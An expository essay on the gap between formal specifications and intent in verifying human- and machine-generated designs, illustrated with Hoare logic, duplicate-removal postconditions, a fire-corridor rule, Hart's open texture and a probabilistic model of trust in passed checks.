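# Specification gaps in the formal verification of machine-generated designs

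## What a formal check compares, and what it assumes

Formal verification methods use a computer and mathematical logic to establish that a design meets a written specification. The design can be a program, a circuit description or a building plan. Until recently, experts had to write most of the harder proofs by hand, so people mostly reserved these methods for designs in which errors are dangerous or expensive, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. Language models now write designs in bulk, and a growing share of the proofs as well. This has drawn attention to a limit the methods have always had. The computer checks whether the design meets the specification, but not whether the specification expresses what anybody wanted.

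### From intent to verifier

The *intent* is what the rule-maker or user wants, whether or not anyone has put it into words. The *rule* is the requirement as people state it, in a regulation, a standard, a technical document or a one-line request. The *specification* is a version of the rule in a language that a machine can check. The *design* is what a person or a model produces, and the *verifier* is a program that tests or proves whether the design satisfies the specification.

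Suppose a fire authority's intent is that everybody can get out of a burning building quickly, and its rule is that corridors must be at least 1.2 metres wide. A programmer turns the rule into a specification that every object labelled "corridor" in the plan file must have a width value of 1.2 or more. Someone then draws a plan, which is the design, and the verifier passes it if those width values are large enough. The plan can pass even if a pillar stands in the middle of one corridor, the draughtsman labelled another one "lobby", or 1.2 metres is too narrow for the crowd, because the verifier checks only whether the design meets the specification.

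(The word "specification" is less settled than this makes it sound. Chechik, Kang and colleagues, in *Specification Engineering*, report on a seminar in September 2025 at which leading researchers on the subject found that they did not agree on what a specification is. Some meant a description of a program's expected behaviour; others would count nearly any software artifact, code included. For formal verification the narrow sense matters: a text precise enough for a verifier to hold a design against it.)

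Engineers call the two questions that the chain raises verification and validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as showing that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Systems pass verification and then fail validation often enough that NASA's *Product Validation* devotes a box to them, with redesign, renegotiation or cancellation to follow. NASA validates products by putting them in front of the people who will operate them. In formal methods, validation comes earlier and means checking that the specification is the right one. A working group at the September 2025 seminar described it as ensuring that the formal model corresponds to the real world, or to the picture in the stakeholders' heads. No proof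 tool can make that comparison alone, because neither the real world nor the stakeholders' picture is written in logic.

### Reading a Hoare triple

Specifications for programs usually come in two parts. A *precondition* states which inputs are allowed, and a *postcondition* states which outputs are acceptable. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare linked the two to a program in a notation now written as {P} C {Q} (Hoare put the braces around the program). This means that if P is true before program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. For example, {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1} means that if x is greater than zero and the program sets y to x plus one, then y ends up greater than one.

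Hoare's own worked example shows why the phrase "and C finishes" matters. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y is no greater than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition requires that r be less than y and that x = r + y × q. For 7 divided by 2, the remainder goes from 7 to 5, 3 and then 1 while the quotient rises to 3, and 7 = 1 + 2 × 3.

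Hoare proved this program correct for the precondition "true", which here means any non-negative whole numbers, including y = 0. When y = 0, the program subtracts nothing from r on each pass, so it loops forever. The proof is still valid, because the triple only covers runs that end. Hoare called the proved property necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and listed the lack of any proof of termination among the method's deficiencies. Later versions of the logic can require termination too. Under that requirement the proof would fail at y = 0, and somebody would have to add y > 0 to the precondition. One of the field's founding papers therefore contains a correctly proved program that can hang, because its specification left out termination, which a person dividing two numbers wants.

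### One request, two specifications

Experts know to look for termination, but ordinary language causes more trouble. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" has two sensible readings. One is to keep a single copy of every number, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. The other is to remove every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A typical language model writes a program for the first reading without asking which is meant.

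Here is a Python postcondition for each reading. Lahiri supplies the one for the drop-repeated reading, and the other follows the same pattern.

```
# Keep one copy of each number
all(x in result for x in numbers)
all(x in numbers for x in result)
all(result.count(x) == 1 for x in result)

# Drop every number that occurs more than once
all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
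```

In words, the keep-one postcondition requires that every input number appear in the result, that the result contain nothing else, and that no number appear in it twice. The drop-repeated postcondition requires that everything in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that every number which occurs exactly once in the input survive. Running both programs on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and holding each answer against each postcondition gives four outcomes:

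| Program and its answer | Keep-one specification | Drop-repeated specification |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-one program: [1, 2, 3, 4] | Passes | Fails: 2 occurs twice in the input |
| Drop-repeated program: [1, 3, 4] | Fails: 2 is missing | Passes |

The verifier's result is correct in all four cells. If a user wanted [1, 3, 4] and receives the keep-one program with a proof that it meets the keep-one specification, the proof is valid but the specification is wrong for that user. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. A proof closes the part between specification and program but leaves the *specification gap*, which is any difference between what the specification accepts and what the intent accepts.

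A more thorough check would not have helped. Checks come in roughly three strengths. *Testing* runs the program on a finite number of inputs, and as Edsger Dijkstra remarked, it can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. (Our two programs return the same answer on the list [1, 3, 4], so a tester who tried only lists without repeats would never learn that they differ.) *Runtime checking* evaluates the postcondition each time the program is run in real use. It covers every input that occurs, but it slows the program and catches an error only when the error happens. *Proof* covers every input that the precondition allows, including the ones nobody thought of. Moving from tests to proof covers more inputs, but the program is still checked against the same postcondition, so a keep-one postcondition is still wrong for our user.

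It would have helped to show the user the pair [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and [1, 2, 3, 4] and ask whether it matched what they meant. Lahiri holds that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head.

### Too weak and too strong

Lahiri's postcondition for the drop-repeated reading has a small hole of its own. It accepts [1, 1, 3, 4] as an answer for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], because both of its lines concern how often a number occurs in the *input*, and 1 occurs there once. It also accepts [4, 3, 1]. If the user wanted each survivor once and in the original order, then some wrong programs would pass. (The keep-one postcondition above is silent about order too.)

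Such faults go in two directions, which we can define exactly using sets. I is the set of designs that satisfy the intent, and S is the set of designs that satisfy the specification.

- The specification is *faithful* if S = I.
- It is *too weak* if S is not a subset of I: some wrong design passes.
- It is *too strong* if I is not a subset of S: some right design fails.

A specification can both accept wrong programs and reject right ones. For example, if the user meant drop-repeated, the keep-one specification accepts the wrong program and rejects the right one. A misreading often has both effects, whereas leaving a clause out of a postcondition only allows wrong programs to pass.

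Most of the worry about specification gaps concerns specifications that are too weak, because a faulty design can then pass and the result looks exactly like success. When a specification is too strong, a correct design fails, and whoever investigates the failure has a decent chance of finding the fault in the specification.

Making a precondition stricter weakens the specification, because the proof then covers fewer inputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates specification errors with a search routine that takes a sorted list and a number k and returns the leftmost position of k, or −1 if k does not occur. A postcondition for this routine is too weak if it accepts any position of k, and too strong if it does not allow the answer −1. Suppose the postcondition is correct but the precondition requires a strictly increasing list. This excludes valid inputs such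 as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], so the proof covers only lists without repeats, where any position of k is the leftmost. A program that returns position 3 for the number 20 in that list could therefore pass, although the right answer is 1 (positions count from zero). If the precondition instead does not require a sorted list at all, the specification becomes too strong, and a correct binary search fails its proof because it relies on the sorting.

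The literature calls these properties "sound" and "complete", but papers differ on which is which, so readers should check the definitions in each one. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid implementation, and complete if it rejects the incorrect ones. Agarwal and colleagues swap the terms, so that a sound specification accepts only input-output pairs that the informal problem accepts, and a complete one accepts all of them. A postcondition whose only fault is accepting [1, 1, 3, 4] is therefore incomplete by Lahiri's definition and unsound by theirs. Neither usage is a mistake, but anyone who applies one paper's definition to the other's "soundness" score will take it for a measure of the wrong property.

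### What a proof takes for granted

A faithful specification and a valid proof don't guarantee that the finished product will behave as specified. Hoare wrote that the result holds only if the programming language's implementation obeys the axioms used in the proof. He hoped that people would one day prove compilers and hardware correct too, leaving only the reliability of the electronics in doubt.

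*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) lists such conditions for security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal analysis. The first is that the specification matches the published standard. The proofs also cover only the source code, while the machine runs the output of an unverified compiler. The prover cannot analyse some parts, such as the source of random numbers and the network connections, so the proofs assume that the descriptions of those parts are correct. Finally, a proof about a program's results doesn't rule out that its running time leaks a secret key.

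The last condition, the match with the standard, depends mainly on a person reading both documents. Tools can help with some of the others. A verified compiler requires less trust than an ordinary one, and Philipp runs separate tools to look for timing leaks.

### When designs and proofs are cheap

Specialists already knew all this, but for decades the effort required for proof kept it hidden. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) recalls that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, had 8,700 lines of program and around 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature to the kernel later took about a person-year of re-verification. Few teams put in that much effort, and those that did had experts working with the specification for years.

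Donaldson says models' ability to write formal proofs improved sharply in late 2025. Models can invent arguments, but a proof checker rejects every incorrect proof, so an invented argument only wastes time. The work also now needs little scaffolding. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives a general-purpose coding agent a whole lemma, an intermediate theorem, and lets it write the complete proof by any method. In Philipp's project, three modules took about 16 hours of human supervision and 150 euros in model fees. One of them, an encryption scheme named FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving and warns that a single comparison is only illustrative, but even a much smaller saving would allow more people to afford a proof.

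*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) observes that producing proofs and designs by machine has become easier, but establishing trust in them has not kept pace. A checker can reject bad proofs but, as Donaldson notes, it cannot catch a mistake in the specification. In another of Philipp's three modules, an agent implemented SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, and swapped two fields when deriving the session keys, although the standard fixes their order. Every proof still went through, because the proofs for that module established the absence of run-time errors such as overflows, and no specification covered the order of the fields. Even the opening handshake with another SSH program appeared to work. The fault surfaced only when the first encrypted packet came out as nonsense.

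Lahiri adds that people now read less of the code they accept. Models produce code faster than anyone can review it, and the code looks right, so its errors are harder to spot than a tired programmer's. If nobody reads the design, the specification is the last place where a person can notice a mismatch with what was intended.

*SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of coding agents resolving issues in real software, provides the best measurement of which part of the task is now difficult. Unaided, the agent resolved 85.0% of the issues. Given a correct formal specification, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on which of three verification tools it used. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but the specification added an average of 6.9 percentage points over that information alone. When the agent had to write its own specification and verify its code against it,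 its results did not improve. Requiring it to go on to complete the verified implementation changed the result by at most 1.6 points, so neither the code nor the proof was the main obstacle.

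## How a design can pass its check and still break the rule

A specification gap can open at any step between the intent and the verifier, and the repair depends on where it opened. The fire authority's invented corridor rule, now limited to exits, is enough to illustrate the main kinds: "every exit corridor shall be at least 1.2 m wide". The programmer formalises it like this:

```
for every corridor c:
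    if c has the tag "exit", then width(c) >= 1.2
```

A plan has a limited number of corridors, so a short loop can evaluate the formula for all of them with certainty. A stronger verifier would return the same answer. A consistency check can catch some gaps by looking for requirements that no design can meet together. Others need more data about the building, and several need a person to decide what the rule means.

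| Kind of gap | Example | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak translation | Average width 1.47 m, pinch point 0.9 m: passes | A corrected formula, plus the width at every point |
| Vacuity | Escape corridors 0.7 m wide without the "exit" tag: passes | An automatic warning, which a person then interprets |
| Too strong a translation | Lawful plan with a 0.9 m passage to the boiler room: fails | A corrected formula, after a trial on plans known to be lawful |
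| Wrong model | Width field 1.2 m, walls 1.1 m apart: passes | More data |
| Missing requirement | Cabinets leave 0.8 m of a 1.5 m corridor: passes | A human decision to add a requirement |
| Conflict between rules | Protected walls 1.1 m apart: no plan satisfies both rules | A consistency check finds it, and a person decides which rule gives way |
| Ambiguity | 1.25 m between walls, 1.15 m beside the handrail: depends on the reading | A human decision |
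| Vagueness | "Adequate width", corridor 1.1 m: no definite answer | A human decision, which data can inform |

### Errors in translation

Suppose the plan file stores one width per corridor, and the drawing software fills it in with the average. A corridor 20 m long is 1.5 m wide, except for one metre where a chimney narrows it to 0.9 m. The average is (19 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.9) / 20 = 1.47 m, so the corridor passes a check for a width of at least 1.2 m. The formula should have required 1.2 m at every point, which the program can evaluate only if it has the shape of the walls. A consistency check would not catch the error, because requiring an average of at least 1.2 m doesn't contradict anything.

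Programmers can make the same mistake with sorting. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely developers tell models what they want, recommends testing a sorting function on thousands of random lists. Its example test amounts to this:

```
def looks_sorted(items):
    output = sort(items)
    return all(output[i] <= output[i+1]
               for i in range(len(output) - 1))
```

The test checks that no item in the output is greater than the one after it. A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list passes every time, since an empty list has no neighbouring items to compare. It could also be proved to pass for all possible lists. The test omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The essay also includes an ordinary test, that [1, 3, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3], which the empty-list function would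 fail because the test specifies the whole output for that input. A general property covers every input but may specify only part of the output.

The empty list passes because the loop has no items to check, and a building can pass for the same reason. For example, a draughtsman might label the escape corridors "escape route" instead of "exit" and draw them all 0.7 m wide. A "for every" statement is false only if it has a counterexample, which here would be a corridor tagged "exit" and narrower than 1.2 m. No corridor has that tag, so the plan passes. Logicians call a statement *vacuously true* when it is true because it has no cases to apply to. A formula requiring every "exit" corridor to be *narrower* than 1.2 m would also be true of this plan, so we can't learn anything about the corridors' widths from the pass.

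Impossible assumptions have the same effect. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an example from FaithformBench, which tests models that translate mathematics into formal statements. The testers supplied a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition never holds, and the false claim has a valid proof.

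Software can detect vacuity without information about intent. It only has to check that at least one corridor has the tag, or that some value satisfies the assumptions. Chip designers check their assertions about circuits for the same fault. A person still has to interpret the warning, because a vacuous pass can be correct. For example, a kiosk whose only room opens onto the street has no exit corridors, so its plan should pass.

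A logical error can also make the formula too strong. If the programmer writes "and" in place of "if … then", the formula requires every corridor to both have the exit tag and be at least 1.2 m wide. A plan with two 1.5 m exit corridors and a 0.9 m passage to the boiler room is lawful, because the passage is not an exit. But it would fail the check, even if the passage were 3 m wide. A consistency check would miss the error, since a building in which every corridor is a wide exit satisfies the formula. Running the formula on a few plans already known to be lawful would quickly expose it.

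*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports this slip in 15 of the 161 reference specifications in CLEVER, a set of small programming problems. People had written those specifications by hand in the proof language Lean. Sosso and colleagues had AI agents write their own specification for each problem and try to prove it equivalent to the reference. When a proof failed, the agents had to explain why. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the error was a recurring mistake in writing Lean, such as the misplaced "and" or a missing pair of parentheses. In 21 problems, the specification expressed a wrong interpretation of the task.

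Vacuity also affected the benchmark's scoring. On two problems, the benchmark accepted the agent's specification as equivalent to the reference because no program could satisfy either one.

A proof attempt is a poor way to discover that a specification is too weak. In the audit, agents running Claude wrote a program and proved it correct for 13 of the 17 problems where the error had weakened the specification, but for only 21 of the other 64 faulty problems. This split is rough, because Sosso and colleagues inferred from the type of error whether it had weakened the specification.

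Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate the problem with the textbook theorem that a continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of numbers reaches a highest value. A faithful version states that the set contains a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the translator omits the requirement that the set be non-empty, the statement becomes false, because an empty set contains no x. Any attempt to prove it will fail, and somebody may ask why. If the translator instead swaps the order, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the statement is trivially true, because x can be y itself. The proof checker accepts this version, although it doesn't establish that f reaches a highest value.

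### When the file does not match the building

A plan can pass a correct formula if its data are wrong. Someone moves a wall, leaving the wall coordinates 1.1 m apart, but forgets to update the width field in the same file, which still contains 1.2. The plan passes. Here more data does close the gap, because a program can calculate the width from the coordinates, or compare the two and report the mismatch. But this only makes the file consistent. If the builders put 5 cm of plaster on each side of a corridor drawn at 1.2 m, the finished corridor is 1.1 m wide, and nobody will know until they measure it.

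Software has the same problem when a model translates a program into a language suited to proofs, because the proof then applies to the translation. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model-written version of ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers. The real code records votes so that a new vote can overwrite an old one, but the model's version kept the old votes too. Running the program and its translation on the same generated inputs and comparing the results catches some of these differences with little effort. A stronger verifier can also help here, unlike with the corridor formula, because engineers can prove that a translator preserves the meaning of every program it handles, as the developers of CompCert did for their C compiler. Tolmach and Klaus note that a language model acting as translator offers no comparable guarantee.

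### Missing and conflicting requirements

A design can pass its check and still defeat the rule's purpose, even when the formula translates the rule exactly and the file matches the building. Suppose a tenant lines a 1.5 m corridor with cabinets 0.7 m deep, leaving 0.8 m to walk through. The corridor still passes because its walls are 1.5 m apart, although the fire authority wanted people to be able to get out. The rule has no requirement about obstructions, so adding the cabinets to the plan file would change nothing until somebody also added that requirement.

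*On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution* (Zowghi and Gervasi, 2003) explains why no tool can find all such omissions. A program can look for inconsistencies by examining the requirements alone, but completeness depends on everything the customer needs, including anything the requirements leave out. A tool can still catch the simplest omissions, such as a clause marked "to be determined" or an undefined term. However, there is no absolute measure of what is missing, since "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself".

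Adding requirements can also create conflicts. A second invented rule might require the walls of historic buildings to stay where they are. If a historic building has an exit corridor with walls 1.1 m apart, no plan for it can satisfy both rules. In another historic building, where the corridor walls are 1.5 m apart, the two rules are compatible until a third requires 0.2 m of fire-resistant lining on each wall, which leaves 1.1 m. Any two of these three rules can be satisfied together, so a tool that compared rules only in pairs would miss the conflict. Zowghi and Gervasi criticise much of the earlier research for treating inconsistency as a relation between two parts of a specification.

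A solver given all the rules and the facts about the building can find both conflicts, but it can't determine whether safety or preservation should take priority. If the programmer quietly leaves out the preservation rule to settle this, a plan that moves the old wall will pass its check and still break that rule. Zowghi and Gervasi warn that deleting a requirement to restore consistency often makes the specification less complete.

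### Which width, and how much of it

The rule is *ambiguous*, meaning that it has more than one reading, because it doesn't define "wide". Suppose that two walls are 1.25 m apart and a handrail sticks out 0.1 m from one of them. The corridor complies if "wide" means the distance from wall to wall, but not if it means the clear space of 1.15 m. Both readings are definite, and neither contains a contradiction that a consistency check could find. Measuring the corridor again won't show which one is right either, so the rule-maker has to choose.

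A definition by Mohammad and Sheikh shows how ambiguity limits even a perfect translator. They consider all the formal readings that competent mathematicians would accept for a sentence, and give each reading a probability. A specification F is *ε-faithful* if

Pr[F is provably equivalent to a randomly drawn reading] ≥ 1 − ε.

If 70% of building officials mean clear width and 30% mean wall to wall, a clear-width formula matches a randomly drawn official's reading with probability 0.7, so the smallest possible ε is 0.3. This minimum can fall only if more officials agree on a reading.

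In thirteen of the CLEVER problems, the reference was sound, but the agents kept arriving at a different but defensible reading. When Sosso and colleagues told Claude to write down every admissible reading, the number of problems where it matched the reference rose only from 61 to 65, out of the 80 with sound references.

If the rule demanded "adequate width" instead of 1.2 m, it would be *vague*, because "adequate" has no sharp boundary, even if it has only one meaning. Nobody would accept 0.4 m or object to 3 m, but sensible people could disagree about 1.1 m. The verifier needs a number, so somebody has to pick one, much as Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, stipulate that a man is "tall" if he is at least 1.835 m. Evacuation trials might show how many minutes 200 people need to leave through corridors of various widths, but somebody must still decide how many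 minutes are too many. If a programmer picks 1.0 m where the fire authority would have insisted on 1.2 m, corridors between those widths will pass when they should fail.

The cabinets were a case of *incompleteness*, where a needed requirement is missing even though the wording may be entirely clear. Incompleteness is harder to notice than ambiguity or vagueness. A careful programmer has to stop at an ambiguous or vague word to ask which width is meant, or how much is enough, but can formalise every word of the corridor rule without thinking of cabinets.

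### Hart on the cases nobody foresaw

A rule-maker could close many of these gaps by writing a longer rule that defines "corridor", "exit" and "width" and lists forbidden obstructions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a longer rule could never close all of them.

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gives the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate at all. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Logical deduction can't resolve these cases, because it can start only after someone has classified the toy car as a vehicle or not, and that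 person, Hart wrote, "must take the responsibility of deciding".

Hart later called this feature of general words *open texture*, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In a 1945 passage quoted by Shapiro and Roberts, Waismann distinguished it from vagueness. More accurate rules can remedy vagueness, he argued, but not open texture, because nobody can foresee every gap through which doubt might enter. His examples were outlandish, such as a cat that grows to a gigantic size. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, points out that Hart's examples are everyday things, and considers the difference one of degree. For building rules, everyday cases like Hart's toy car in a park are more troublesome because they actually occur.

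*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's book *The Concept of Law* (1961), gives his fullest explanation of why even a detailed rule can't deal with toy cars in advance. Legislators are "men, not gods", so they don't know all the combinations of circumstances that the future will bring. As a result, their aim is also partly undetermined. When they banned cars, they decided that peace and quiet in the park mattered more than driving through it, but they left open whether it mattered more than the pleasure of children with electric toy cars, since nobody had raised the question. Lawyers can't fill the gap with rules of interpretation, because those rules also consist of general words that need interpreting.

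The second handicap is that the rule-makers may have had no intent about a particular design. For example, a corridor might have a motorised partition that narrows it to 1.0 m in normal use, to make room for offices, and widens it to 1.6 m when the fire alarm sounds. If the rule-makers never weighed office space against the risk that a motor fails, there is no intent about partitions for a programmer to recover. I, the set of designs that the intent accepts, then has no definite boundary at this point, so no specification can be faithful there. The authority would have to decide whether to accept the partition, and that decision would settle part of what the rule means.

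A verifier, meanwhile, returns an answer for the partition immediately. Hart described lawyers' habit of "freezing" a rule by treating some features of the plain case as necessary and sufficient, whatever else is true. This makes the rule predictable, but it settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they are. A formal specification freezes its rule in the same way. The partition fails if the plan file stores the width with the alarm off and passes if it stores the width with the alarm on, so a programmer who never thought about partitions has decided the result.

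The formula's terms have no open texture. A tag is either present or absent, and 1.19 is less than 1.2. (Zeifert notes that Waismann contrasted empirical concepts with mathematical ones, whose texture is closed. This is one reason it is easier to specify a sorted list of numbers than a safe building.) But somebody has to decide which parts of a building get the tag "exit", and that is as hard as deciding what the ordinary word covers. Better data entry can make the tagging more uniform without making it right for an unforeseen case.

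Hart still saw a use for precise rules. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* presents every legal system as a compromise between rules people can apply without consulting an official and questions better left until a case arises. Precise rules work well where one easily identified feature almost always outweighs the rest, as with the rule against killing. Where circumstances vary too much, a legislature can set a loose standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and let a body that knows the industry fill in the details. A minimum corridor width is a fair candidate for a formula, much better than "a safe means of escape". A checking system could make the same compromise by approving or rejecting standard corridors automatically and sending unusual ones to an official.

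For that to work, a program must be able to recognise the standard cases from the words or tags alone. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, his reply to Hart, denied that words have such a core of standard cases. He held that interpreters look for the aim of a whole provision, not the meaning of single words. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's counterexample, a military truck in perfect working order displayed in the park as a war memorial. Anyone would call the truck a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

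Suppose a maritime museum displays a 0.8 m passageway from an old ship with its original exit sign, though no visitor would ever escape through it. The draughtsman sees the sign and adds the tag, and the plan fails because the passageway is too narrow. A 1.5 m corridor with the same sign and tag passes, even though it ends in a walled courtyard. If Fuller was right, a person also needs to review some corridors that look standard, and a program can't identify those corridors from the tags.

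## Theory: how much a passed check should raise trust

A design is right if it satisfies the intent. How likely a design is to be right once it has passed its check depends partly on the specification and partly on how good the designs were before anybody checked them.

Let *p* be the chance that a design is right before the check, *a* the chance that a right design passes, and *d* the chance that the specification catches a wrong one. A design is right and passes with probability pa. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Dividing the right passes by all the passes gives

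P(right given passed) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

A specification that is too weak lowers d, and one that is too strong lowers a. The table applies the formula to 1,000 designs, with a = 1, meaning every correct design passes. The values of p and d are illustrative, not measured.

| p | d | Right designs that pass | Wrong designs that pass | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
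| 0.7 | 0.9 | 700 | 30 | 96% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 700 | 150 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 53% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a design is right by a / (1 − d). For a = 1 and d = 0.9, the factor is ten. A pass then raises the odds from 7 to 3 to 70 to 3 (96% confidence) for a model that is usually right, but from 1 to 9 to only 10 to 9 (53%) for one that is usually wrong. For d = 0.5 the odds double, and for d = 0 they don't change. So calling a design "verified" doesn't by itself justify any particular level of trust.

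Rejecting right designs does less damage to trust. If a falls to 0.5 in the top row, 350 right designs pass along with the 30 wrong ones, and the share of passed designs that are right drops only from 96% to 92%. The main drawback is that somebody has to redo the other 350 right designs.

Retrying until a design passes doesn't make the passed design more likely to be correct. In the bottom row, 19% of designs pass. If the model makes up to 20 independent attempts at each task and returns the first that passes, more than 98% of tasks end with a passed design, but 47% of those designs are still wrong. A high acceptance rate (the share of generated designs that the verifier passes) is therefore poor evidence of quality. If the model also learns from each rejection, the share of passed designs that are wrong may rise, because the errors that survive are the ones the specification can't catch.

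### When the design and the specification share a mistake

A single value of d does not distinguish between kinds of error. Suppose that of the 300 wrong designs in the top row, 200 contain slips, such as a loop that stops one step early, and 100 implement a misreading of the rule. If a separate author reads the rule independently and writes a specification that catches 90% of each kind, 30 wrong designs pass and 96% of the passing designs are right, as before.

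If one model writes both the design and the specification and carries the same misreading into both, d is zero for misreadings. All 100 misread designs then pass, along with 20 slips, and the share of right designs falls to 700 out of 820, or 85%. Even a specification that caught every slip would raise the share only to 700 out of 800, or 87.5%.

If 60% of the people who ask a model to remove duplicates want to keep one copy of each repeated item, and the model always writes both the program and the specification for that reading, then 60% of them have the right program both before and after the proof.

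A separate author can misread the rule too, so independence is valuable mainly because it makes misreadings visible. If two people misread the rule differently, the design and the specification will disagree, the check will fail, and somebody will have to ask which is right.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) wrote in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof that a program meets its specification "has value only if the specifications and the program are independently derived". They added that the two rarely stay independent in real projects, because when a program fails, programmers change it with the specification in mind, or change the specification with the program in mind. By the formula, "only if" is too strong, because a specification from the same author still catches most of the slips. In the example, it raises the share of right designs from 70% to 85%.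 Raising the share further, to 96%, requires a second reading of the rule.

### Who has to read a proof

The remark about independence was part of a broader attack on program verification. De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem after others have listened to the proof, read it, restated it in their own terms, generalised it and used the result elsewhere without running into a contradiction. Hardly anyone derives a theorem step by step in formal logic, so the trust doesn't come from that. A published proof alone is weak evidence. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before somebody found the fatal flaw. An American and a Japanese group of topologists produced proofs of contradictory results about the same object, exchanged them, and could not find a mistake in either.

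De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the proof, so the programmer has to take it on faith. They thought this faith would make systems more fragile. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because such errors "should not occur in verified programs".

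Six months later, Communications of the ACM printed a batch of replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from its axioms or it doesn't, and that a vote can't decide which. W. D. Maurer, who taught verification, compared verifiers with compilers, which people trust even though nobody reads the machine code they produce either.

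Maurer has turned out to be right that people don't need to read a proof, only to trust the proof checker. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that Claude wrote a billion lines in the proof language Rocq for a single project, which is more than anyone could read. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, but they were wrong, since the seL4 kernel has now been verified. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalls that when an editor chose their paper for an anthology of classics, a colleague complained that it was a polemical overreach, which is fair as far as this prediction goes.

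Their account of how people come to trust a theorem still applies to specifications, because no checker can tell whether a specification matches what was intended. Keles notes that when people called seL4 or the CompCert compiler "formally verified", they could assume that the proved properties weren't trivial, because reviewers had examined them, other researchers had built on them, and the authors had reputations to lose. Both systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and the number of reviewers has not kept pace. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead state which properties of which system have been proved.

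Maurer had already accepted the main limitation in 1979, writing that "we have no way of proving what users want". He added that the specification usually has more bugs than the program. His example was a verified program that sends a customer a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't. Another correspondent, Richard Hill, had worked on statistical software for ten years and could not recall a case where a proof of correctness would have been useful. He had found coding errors easy to fix once they were found, but errors in the specification often meant rewriting much of the system.

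In their response, De Millo and colleagues asked why anyone would bother programming if writing a formal specification was less error-prone. The question was rhetorical in 1979, because a person had to write the program. Now a model can write it, and the person can spend that time on the specification.

### The model and the world

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States after its radar signals bounced off the rising moon. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

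Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof would not have prevented this false alarm. Engineers who build a computer system first form a *model*, a simplified picture of the part of the world that concerns them. They write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. A proof shows that the two agree, but not that the model matches the world, and Smith held that no theory existed for determining whether it does. The designers at Thule had left the moon out of their model. Anyone writing a specification from the same model would have left it out too, so d would have been zero for that error, as it is for a shared misreading.

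Specifications are hard to get right even for purely mathematical problems. Smith imagines a program that must factor a number C into A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. Somebody adds that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. This specification looks repairable, because a mathematician can list the few exceptions. A refrigerator, another of Smith's examples, is harder to specify. A buyer might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts, a volume of half a cubic metre and a price, and still receive a cool plastic bag or a machine that throws things across the kitchen. The specification is also too strong, since a good refrigerator will fail the temperature requirement if the customer runs a toaster inside it.

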